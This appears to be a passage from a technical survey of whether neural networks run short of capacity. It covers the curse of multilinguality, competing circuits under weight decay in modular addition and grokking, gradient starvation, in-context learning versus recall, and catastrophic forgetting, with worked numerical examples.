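Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, gave this crowding its usual name, the "curse of multilinguality". They trained models of a fixed size on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language tested. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

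Conneau and colleagues also widened the network. A model of width 960 trained on 30 languages matched one of width 768 trained on 7. This is close to the test for scarcity proposed earlier, which adds capacity and leaves the other tasks in place, and it suggests that the 30 languages had been short of capacity at the smaller width. But a model of width 1,152 trained on 100 languages still lagged, which they attributed to keeping the vocabulary the same size for all three models.

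*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) later reached a similar conclusion in a larger experiment, which covered more than 8,400 small models with up to 45 million parameters. Adding text in other languages helped languages with little text of their own, as long as the model had enough capacity. As the datasets grew, the added text began to hurt languages with little text as well as those with a lot.

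### The price of another language

Adding languages to a fixed amount of training also leaves less text for each one, so worse results need not mean a lack of room. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, separated the two effects with 774 training runs, using models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They fitted the loss on a language with

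L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters (not the width), and D is the amount of text in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last term is the loss due to limited text. If φ is positive, each added language increases the loss due to limited model size. If ψ is negative, training on other languages partly makes up for missing text in the tested language.

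The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so doubling the number of languages raises the size term by about 8% and lowers the text term by about 3%. Other languages both crowd the model and help it, but each effect is small. With the same model size and the same text per language, adding languages raises the loss unless the text term is at least roughly three times as large as the size term.

The same formula shows how much larger a model must be to serve more languages equally well. In *ATLAS*, a summary of the study for developers, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) give the figures for twice as many languages and call the increase "a mild capacity tax". The table shows the most efficient combination, with each value relative to the original model.

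| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 | 1.66 | 0.83 | 1.96 |
| 4 times | 1.40 | 2.74 | 0.69 | 3.84 |

Training four separate models, each with a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the parameters and compute of one such model. A single shared model for all the languages needs only 1.4 times the parameters but 3.84 times the compute. Sharing therefore saves about 65% of the parameters but only 4% of the training compute.

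This saving doesn't prove that languages share circuits, because unrelated circuits that are rarely active together can also use the same neurons. The negative ψ is better evidence of shared learning, since storing unrelated circuits more compactly wouldn't make up for missing text.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other in models with 2 billion parameters. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language, then measured how many tokens a model trained on an equal mixture of two languages needed to reach the same loss in the first. If the second language has no effect, the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens, because only half of them are in the first language, and the score is zero. The score is positive if the model needs fewer tokens than that, which means the second language helps, and negative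 if it needs more, which means the second language hinders learning of the first.

The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training data. Pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. A typical partner slowed learning, but less so when the two languages shared a script. A score of zero already accounts for each language getting half of the text, so the smaller share can't explain the slowdown. The cause could be a lack of capacity, or gradients that interfere with each other even when the network has spare capacity.

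Help was also often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (correlation −0.11). French and Spanish affected each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi did not. English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table. Because of this asymmetry, a single number can't fully describe how strongly two tasks compete.

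### Many languages without a penalty

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse of multilinguality in some conditions. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English and the rest split among 25 to 400 other languages. When each language appeared in proportion to the text available on the web, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 languages. When the team gave extra weight to rarer languages, the loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

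Separate runs with 1.1-billion-parameter models varied the share of English in the training text. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the models began to do worse in the other languages once English made up more than about 40% of the text. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added to that, English could reach 60% with little effect on them. Much of the apparent crowding in the fixed-total runs therefore came from having less text in the other languages.

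Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the curse comes mainly from models' limited capacity to absorb text of any kind and from the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages, rather than from the number of languages. Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Longpre and colleagues, who gave every language an equal share. When languages appear in natural proportions, the last few hundred have very little text. Most of their features would have low utility, and a model could leave them out with almost no increase in its average loss. We would expect a stable loss on English both from a model with ample room and from one that has barely learned the rarest languages.

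### Shared meanings and separate words

A recent proof shows that dimensions, at least, need not be scarce. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, considered a space with one point for each concept in each language. They required three things of it:

- Every language must have the same pattern of similarities between concepts.
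- Translations of a concept must lie closer to each other than to any other concept.
- No two points may be so close that a network can't tell them apart.

The construction gives each point two sets of coordinates, one for the concept and one for the language. All languages use the same concept coordinates, so "dog" and "Hund" differ only in their language coordinates. Adding languages doesn't require more concept dimensions, and the number of language dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

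Trained models seem to do something similar. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that language models use mostly the same circuits to process equivalent questions in different languages, even when no language dominates the training text. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to switch the language of the answer.

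Bafna and colleagues conclude that the curse seen in practice comes from data and training conditions. But their proof concerns where the points lie, and a model also needs weights that map each word to the right point. Suppose each of 7,000 languages has 10,000 words, and each word matches one of 10,000 concepts in no predictable way. Each match takes about 13 bits to specify, so all 70 million take roughly 930 million bits. Storing them at 2 bits per parameter would take 465 million parameters. Related languages share many similar words, which would reduce the number of bits, but it would still grow with each new vocabulary and not with its logarithm.

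The early experiments also suggest that vocabulary size limited the model more than width did. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of their 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters the same, accuracy rose by 2.8%.

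## Rival circuits for the same task

A network can contain two circuits that give the same answers, such as one that has memorised a set of sums and one that can add. These circuits can compete to reduce the same error, because once either gets the answers right, the other has almost nothing left to correct. They can also compete for a share of the total weight size, which weight decay penalises. Neither kind of competition depends on the number of neurons.

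### How a penalty can exclude a circuit

Suppose that two circuits must together produce an output of 1. The first produces 2 units of output per unit of strength and the second produces 1, so their strengths must satisfy 2s₁ + s₂ = 1. In plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If each strength is a single weight, the penalty is smallest when s₁ = 0.4 and s₂ = 0.2. The weaker circuit survives because a small weight adds very little to the penalty. A strength of 0.01, for example, adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squares.

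In most networks a signal passes through several weights in a row, so a circuit's strength is the product of those weights. If s = u·v, many pairs of weights give the same strength. The pair with the smallest sum of squares has two weights of equal size, and that sum is 2|s|. Weight decay therefore acts like a penalty on the absolute values of the strengths, and the solution with the lowest penalty becomes strengths of 0.5 and 0.

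| Strengths (s₁, s₂) | Output | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) proved in *Deep Weight Factorization* that this equivalence holds for any network whose weights are split into such products, and that the effect grows with the number of factors. With three factors, the smallest penalty for a strength s is 3|s|^(2/3). Two equally efficient circuits that split an output of 1 evenly would then have a total penalty of 3.78, compared with 3 if one circuit produced all of it. Ordinary networks also contain products. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay on a neuron's input and output weights favours solutions with few active neurons, and *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) finds a similar effect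 in attention layers, which multiply pairs of weight matrices.

The example also shows how the weaker circuit disappears. Let e be the remaining error, 1 − 2s₁ − s₂, and let the loss be ½e² plus a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength. Strengthening the first circuit lowers ½e² at a rate of 2e per unit, so that circuit grows until 2e = 0.1, which leaves an error of 0.05. At that point, strengthening the second circuit would lower ½e² at a rate of only 0.05 per unit, half the penalty, so the second circuit shrinks to zero. Without the first circuit, it would have grown to a strength of 0.9. The first circuit eliminates the second by reducing the error that the second could have corrected, without taking any of its neurons or weights.

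Weight decay is often described as a limited budget, and in one sense it is, because any solution that minimises the loss plus the penalty also minimises the loss among all networks with the same total squared weight or less. But a layer has a fixed number of dimensions, and the task determines how much one more would reduce the loss, whereas weight decay fixes the penalty per unit of squared weight and lets the total adjust. Adding neurons doesn't change this rate, so a redundant circuit can incur as large a penalty in a wide network as in a narrow one.

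### Which circles survive

Ding and colleagues ran the closest direct test of whether circuits for the same task compete for limited resources. Their network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. It turned each number into a list of 128 trainable values, called its embedding, and passed both embeddings through two layers of 100 neurons each.

A network can do this sum by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding their angles. The numbers can also go round in steps of 2, 3 or more places. The circle with frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/59, which gives 29 distinct circles. A random embedding contains a little of each. After 30,000 training steps, all but 3 to 5 had shrunk almost to nothing.

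The network's 128 dimensions had enough room for all 29 circles. Each circle takes up two dimensions, so all of them would fit at right angles to one another in 58.

Circles that started stronger were more likely to survive. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85 across 10 initial embeddings, each trained 50 times with different starting weights in the other layers. Ding and colleagues also changed the strength of a single circle before training. When they made it much stronger than average, it nearly always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This is good evidence that starting stronger helps a circle survive.

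Early growth also mattered, and a simple classifier that used both initial strength and early growth predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. Unless the data were balanced first, this is little or no better than predicting that every circle dies, which would be right 83% to 90% of the time when 3 to 5 of 29 survive.

More circles survived as the embedding grew from 16 to 128 dimensions, which Ding and colleagues compare to an ecosystem with more resources. But even 16 dimensions have room for eight circles at right angles, more than survived with 128. Another possible explanation is that wider embeddings make the circles' initial strengths more equal. A circle's initial strength is a sum over all the dimensions, and its random variation is about 25% of the average with 16 dimensions but 9% with 128. With smaller initial differences, more circles might survive.

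### What weight decay removes

When Ding and colleagues turned off weight decay, all 29 circles survived, even though the embedding was no wider. As they increased weight decay, the number that survived gradually fell. Stronger weight decay was therefore enough to remove circles that the network had room for.

But the network without weight decay also failed to generalise to sums outside its training data. Its 29 circles may have been little more than leftovers from the random starting point that nothing had erased, so this run doesn't show that 29 working circuits can coexist. Some networks do generalise without weight decay. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports a two-layer network that learned modular addition this way from 80% of the possible sums, the same fraction that Ding and colleagues used.

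With weight decay on, the gradient reaching the embedding became negligible after about 1,000 steps because the network already fitted its training data. From then on, decay dominated. At the settings Ding and colleagues used, each step multiplies a weight that receives no gradient by 0.995, which shrinks it to less than 1% of its original size after 1,000 steps. As in the example with two strengths, a circle disappears because the remaining error is too small to produce a gradient that offsets the decay.

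The shared budget in the sum-of-squares calculation doesn't carry over directly to Ding and colleagues' network, because they trained it with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's gradient and applies the decay separately. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if this method converges when training on all the data at once, the decay limits the size of the largest weight, not the total. With a weight decay of 0.5, no weight could end up larger than 2, but a large weight wouldn't force the others to be smaller. Real training runs may stop far from this limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out the exclusion that Ding and colleagues saw.

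*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) varied the ratio of gradient to decay for each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, using Adam with the decay included in the gradient. In the ordinary run, 92 neurons ended up nearly unused, and participation, a measure of how evenly the neurons share the work, was 0.574. Changing only the decay to even out this ratio raised participation to 0.993 and left no neurons nearly unused. When the gradient and decay were scaled together, leaving the ratio unchanged, the concentrated circuit returned.

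### Circles that need each other

The surviving circles also work together. Ding and colleagues kept only one, two or three circles in the embedding and measured how well the network did the task. With one circle it failed, with two its loss was still considerable, and with three its loss was close to zero.

In principle, one circle is enough to add any two numbers, but the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. In an idealised version of the method, an answer c to the sum a + b scores cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), where k is the circle's frequency. The right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong one scores 0.994. Adding the scores from circles with frequencies 1 and 8 increases this lead from 0.006 to 0.32, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*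 (2025) proves that the number of random frequencies needed for a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

A network with one circle could also increase the lead by making its weights much larger, but weight decay penalizes large weights. The same penalty that eliminates redundant circles therefore favors keeping several complementary ones.

The number needed also depends on which circles they are. Ding and colleagues trained networks whose embeddings started with only the two circles that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. Those two were enough, and the networks reached a low loss faster than networks that started with the full set. When the networks started with two random circles instead, others grew back until at least three remained. A network that started with only its best circle ended up with four. They never managed to train a network that ended up with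 just one.

To describe how the circles affect each other during training, they fitted a set of linear equations. If xᵢ is the strength of circle i, then

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ.

The coefficient aᵢⱼ gives the effect of circle j on the growth of circle i. If it is −0.2 and circle j has a strength of 3, circle j slows the growth of circle i by 0.6 per unit of time. If the coefficient is positive, circle j speeds up the growth of circle i. The constant bᵢ covers growth or decline that doesn't depend on any circle's strength.

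Ding and colleagues first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey and which include products such as xᵢxⱼ. These equations fitted the measured growth rates closely but had too many free coefficients, and errors built up when the researchers used them to predict a whole run. The linear equations tracked the runs well, even with most coefficients forced to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were negative, indicating competition, and others were positive, indicating help.

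These coefficients are weaker evidence of interaction than the experiments that removed circles. The fit covers only the first 1,000 steps, and it describes how strengths change together without establishing that one circle causes another to shrink. A linear equation also makes a rival's effect independent of a circle's own size, so it could predict a negative strength for a circle that has already vanished. A better test would be to change one circle's strength midway through training and check whether the others respond as the coefficients predict.

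### A race inside each neuron

Later work on modular addition found that frequencies compete within single neurons. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, a task with 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron started with a random mixture of frequencies and ended with only one. The network as a whole kept all 11 because different neurons ended with different frequencies.

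He and colleagues proved that when the initial weights are small, each frequency in a neuron at first grows at a rate that depends only on its own state, so none initially holds another back. One frequency still comes to dominate the neuron, because growth speeds up as the weights get larger and a small lead becomes overwhelming. The dominant frequency is the one that starts with relatively large weights and with its input and output waves well aligned.

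Each neuron gives a noisy answer, and for some pairs of numbers it gives almost no signal. Adding up many neurons with different frequencies and alignments cancels most of the noise. For a fixed number of neurons, He and colleagues found that the right answer's lead over the other answers was largest when the network used all the frequencies.

With a quarter of the sums held back and weight decay added, the losing frequencies first grew along with the winner while the network memorised its training data. Weight decay later pruned them, and accuracy on the unseen sums rose. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar result using equations in which the frequencies evolve independently and weight decay sets a common threshold that each must cross to survive. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows, however, that a single neuron trained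 without weight decay need not settle on one frequency.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

The circles all use the same method, but the rival circuits in grokking use different ones. A network groks when it fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new examples only much later. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this delay to a contest between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that generalises by computing the answer. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay then favours a shift to the generalising circuit.

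Their theory predicts a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient, because every new example gives the memorising circuit more to store, while a circuit that can add needs no change. Varma and colleagues tested this with small transformers that added modulo 113. They forced some networks to memorise by giving them random answers, and found that as the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights for the same confidence, while networks that used the general method did not.

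The theory also predicts that grokking can run backwards. Varma and colleagues continued training networks that had learned to add, using only some of the original examples. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on unseen sums fell sharply to almost zero. The threshold was the same for all the strengths of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts, because changing the penalty on weights doesn't change which circuit needs fewer of them. The network hadn't shrunk and had no new task to learn, but memorising the remaining examples now took fewer weights than adding, so memorisation replaced the addition circuit.

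Near the critical amount of training data, both circuits can persist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums. At least six settled at intermediate accuracy, one of them at 83%.

A theorem in the same paper generalises the example with two strengths. Suppose two circuits give identical outputs on the training data, and multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. If κ is at least 2, squared weight decay eliminates the less efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, both survive, and their outputs are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the size of the weights each circuit needs for a standard output. In one of the paper's simulations, κ is 1.2 and the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large, so at the optimum it contributes one eighth as much as the generalising circuit.

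Some of the trained networks kept a mixture, even though a transformer multiplies signals by several layers of weights, which would seem to put it in the first case. The theorem may not apply to them directly, because real circuits can share weights and don't give identical outputs on every example. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studied networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers mixed in, and found memorisation and generalisation together, at different frequencies. We would expect this if each removes error that the other can't, since a rule for addition doesn't predict which answers are wrong.

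The main objection to the efficiency account is that networks can grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) argues that the account is wrong, because its networks grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights grew. The growth alone doesn't show this, because efficiency is a comparison of weights at equal confidence, and confidence also tends to rise during training. The absence of weight decay is a bigger problem, since nothing in the stated theory would then penalise the memorising circuit.

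Other experiments examine whether a network keeps a general circuit after forming it. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay after a network had grokked a bracket-matching task, and the general method survived. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained a network on the original data without weight decay for about ten million steps, and the network lost the ability to generalise that it had gained. Weight decay is probably one of several causes of grokking, as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also concludes from the surveys it cites.

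### When one feature uses up the error

A circuit can also keep a rival from forming. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, for which the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to wrong answers. With two classes, this probability is 0.5 at the start of training. Once one feature has raised the probability of the right answer to 99.3%, it is 0.007, so the gradient for learning any other feature is about a seventieth of its original size. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

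In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network of 500 neurons to separate two groups of points in a plane. In the first version of the task, the network needed both coordinates and learned a curved boundary that used them. They then shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups along the horizontal axis, so the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to separate them. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate, although using both would have allowed a boundary farther from the points. Longer training, weight decay and other architectures didn't change this. The network had enough neurons to use both coordinates, since it had done so in the first version.

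One feature starves another if networks trained on data where the first is stronger end up responding less to the second. In a simplified model of a wide network with two linked features of unequal strength, the stronger feature provably starves the weaker.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. This stops the strong feature from driving the error almost to zero, so the weaker one keeps receiving a signal. Because the penalty restores the error without deleting the stronger circuit or adding neurons, it tests whether the rival circuits are short of error signal or of neurons.

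In one experiment, a network was trained to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. With ordinary training, the network relied on colour and scored 23.7% on the test. With spectral decoupling, it scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. Both versions still followed colour on blank coloured images, so the second had learned the digits' shapes in addition to colour.

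Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a larger network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, and after ordinary training the network classified about 40% of blond men in the test correctly. A version of spectral decoupling raised this to 83% but lowered overall accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The team used the test conditions to help choose the strength of the penalty in the digit experiment, and tuned it separately for each hair colour in this one. The gains may therefore be smaller where nobody knows which feature is misleading, but they still show that the same networks could hold the neglected features.

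### Two strategies with a shared layer

Two circuits for the same task can depend on each other even while one replaces the other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case in a transformer with two attention layers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image for the model to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

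The network could solve this task by in-context learning, which means finding the matching image in the input and copying its label. It could also recall the character's label from training and look for that label in the input. To test which method the network used, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the input. A network that copies from the matching image then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on recall gives the original.

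In-context learning appeared first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, both strategies were present, and recall slowly took over. The second layer hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, all but the very earliest versions behaved almost as before. The switch took place in the first layer, where attention heads stopped copying from the previous position and began to attend to their own position.

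Recall, which eventually won, also helped in-context learning to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall. Even a second layer trained only on recall worked if they took it from the middle of that training, but by late in training it had become too specialised. Once recall had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared, even on data that allowed both. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

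*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the disappearance of in-context learning as competition for "finite representational capacity". The first layer offers some support for this, because an attention head divides a fixed total of attention among positions and can't attend fully to both the previous position and its own. But the layer had eight heads, and some could in principle have kept the old role. Singh and colleagues' mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning, but the competition is built in as a penalty for using both strategies, so the model can't explain where it comes from.

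Singh and colleagues used the same model to find a way to preserve in-context learning. In the model, recall has a long-term advantage because copying is penalised. Without that penalty, in-context learning should win permanently because it is the faster strategy. They therefore made copying easier by making the matching image in the input identical to the one to be labelled. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and one with 12 layers, although the change added no capacity to either. Varma and colleagues cite earlier work in which in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it, again with no added capacity.

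Other accounts also trace this rivalry to training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes it to a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is, and finds that general strategies can fade even in a one-layer transformer that never forms the usual in-context circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reduces a similar competition to four trainable parameters, three for in-context learning and one for recall from the weights. Training only these four produces much the same rise and fall as training the whole network. Because each strategy has its own parameters in this reduced model, the two cannot be competing for weights, so the rivalry must come from the error that both are trained to remove.

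## Whether forgetting shows a lack of room

In Singh and colleagues' network, recall displaced in-context learning because both reduced the same error. A circuit can also fade because the training data no longer contains errors for it to correct. A network often loses an earlier skill abruptly when it trains on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) contrasts this with people, who can learn new skills without getting worse at old ones.

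Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other digits, then trained it to add two, and it lost the sums with one. Roger Ratcliff found the same loss in networks of several types, and French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) credits all three with bringing it to researchers' attention. A network can forget even when it has room to spare, so losing the old sums doesn't show that the network was full.

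### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Task A has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and task B has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 0. If both weights start at zero, training on A gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which solves A.

On task B, these weights give an output of 1 instead of 0. Both inputs are 1, so the error has the same slope with respect to each weight, and every training step lowers both equally. Training stops at (0.5, −0.5), where B is solved but the output on A has fallen to 0.5.

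| Training | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, A | 1 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.75 and −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, so the network had enough room. It forgot because task B's data did not require w₁ to stay at 1. Alternating between the tasks halves the remaining error on A each time and slowly approaches the joint solution. A quicker fix is to leave out the part of B's update that would change the output on A. Training on B then moves only w₂ and goes straight from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

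Without w₂, the network would be short of room, like the two circuits that had to share one weight in the earlier example. Training on A and then B would end with w₁ at 0, which ruins A, while training on both together would end with w₁ at 0.5, a compromise between them. Better training could reduce the damage to A, but A and B would still conflict.

### Training on both tasks together

One control for any case of forgetting is to train a network of the same size on both tasks together. If it does both well, lack of room did not cause the forgetting. The same conclusion follows if another method gets both skills into the same network, such as replaying old examples or fitting the new task into weights freed by pruning.

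A failure of joint training is weaker evidence, because the network may have needed more training or gradient descent may have missed a solution that exists. How well the network does each task alone also matters, since a network too small for one of the tasks will also fail when trained on both.

*Too Big to Think* (2025) made this comparison with very small transformers, which learned a set of facts either alone or together with addition and subtraction. A model with about 2,000 parameters recalled only 12% of the facts even without the arithmetic. One with about 6,000 recalled all of them when it learned only the facts, but 90% when it also learned arithmetic. One with about 22,000, still a tiny model, recalled all of them in both cases. A shortage of capacity most likely explains the drop in the 6,000-parameter model, because it learned the tasks together and so their order can't have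 caused it.

### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the language model generate these examples itself. They trained a transformer with 2 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time a new one began. When they froze a copy of the model before each new task and mixed in examples sampled from the copy, the forgetting disappeared, so the network had room for all four tasks.

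Replay also worked on ordinary text. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Penalizing any change in the model's predictions on the old kind of text nearly eliminated forgetting, whether that text was real or generated by the model. When they trained only an adapter of extra weights, the model learned less and forgot more than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

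The team taught the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They didn't have Llama's original training data, so they replayed text from another model's training set. Penalising changes in Llama's predictions on this text almost completely prevented forgetting. Training Llama to predict the text itself caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because Llama then had to learn the text as well as Verilog.

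Some methods protect old skills by restricting the direction of each update, as in the two-weight example when only w₂ moved. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) applied this approach to OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Blocking an average of about 47 directions in each row of the weight matrices removed 96% of the forgetting that unrestricted updates caused. An older method that blocked 259 directions per row removed 90%, and the model learned less of the new text. Most of the forgetting therefore came from changes along a small number of directions, and the model could still learn with them blocked.

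### Why larger networks often forget less

If lack of room caused forgetting, larger networks should forget less, and they often do. The best-known evidence is in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022). They pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million pictures, then taught them to tell apart five kinds of object, then five others. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

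But size helped only the pretrained models. Classifiers trained from scratch, with between 14 and 63 million parameters, forgot roughly the same amount at every size. The pretrained models forgot less even when Ramasesh and colleagues stopped their first-task training early so that both kinds started from the same accuracy. In earlier work that they cite, a network trained on a similar sequence lost close to 40% accuracy without protection and 5% with replay. Replay therefore prevented much of the loss without adding any weights.

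Ramasesh and colleagues suggest a different reason why larger models forget less. In larger pretrained models, the activations for different classes were closer to perpendicular, so an update for one class would disturb the others less. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that width also strongly reduces forgetting. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this holds even against deeper networks with the same number of parameters, so total storage cannot explain the difference.

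A network can also seem to forget less because it has learned less of the new task. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained simulated networks of electrical resistors on one task and then another. After a short, fixed amount of training, forgetting appeared to depend on network size. After ten times as much training, networks of every size learned the second task almost completely and severely forgot the first. Comparing forgetting across sizes is therefore informative only if the networks do equally well on the new task.

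Two other studies found that more capacity can increase forgetting. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), networks with one hidden layer learned a curve from 40 data points. Forgetting rose with the number of parameters until the network was about as large as the task required, then fell. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) added unused neurons to networks from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. These networks have an unusually orderly internal structure, in which single weights can control meaningful properties of the picture. Adding more neurons made the networks forget more in every task tested, apparently because fine-tuning turned the extra neurons into new features that did not fit the existing structure. The new tasks were variations produced by the original networks, which probably favoured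 leaving those networks as they were. Even so, a lack of neurons cannot explain forgetting that gets worse when neurons are added.

### Measuring overlap as a network forgets

These experiments measure a network's performance, which is only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. Two studies from 2026 instead tracked individual features to test whether the ones a network loses are those that share directions with others.

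Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, avoided the problem of unknown features by creating the features themselves. They began with lists of feature strengths, most of them zero. A fixed random network turned each list into a signal, and another fixed rule gave it a label. They then trained a second network on only the signals and labels, through a series of tasks that each had its own set of features. A layer that the features had to pass through had fewer dimensions than the number of features in a single task. Two of the versions tested had 50 features, with nine dimensions in the layer in one and five in the other.

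To see how the layer stored a feature, the team fed in a signal containing only that feature and recorded the resulting activations. The length R of this vector is the feature's strength. Its overlap S is the sum of the squares of the other features' components along its direction. The capacity share defined earlier then equals

R² / (R² + S).

With an overlap of 1, a feature of strength 3 has a share of 0.9, and one of strength 0.5 has a share of 0.2.

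Wasilewski and colleagues fitted equations for how quickly each feature gained or lost strength during training. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest, while strong features mostly kept theirs even with high overlap. Sparser features overlapped more but also tended to be stronger, so more superposition didn't necessarily mean more forgetting, and overlap alone predicted it poorly. By the formula above, the vulnerable features are those with a small share of capacity, so crowding does seem to matter in a layer this narrow.

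However, the network used replay throughout, so these results show what is lost despite replay. The team also measured the strength of features rather than how accurately the network used them, and some details of the fitted equations varied from run to run.

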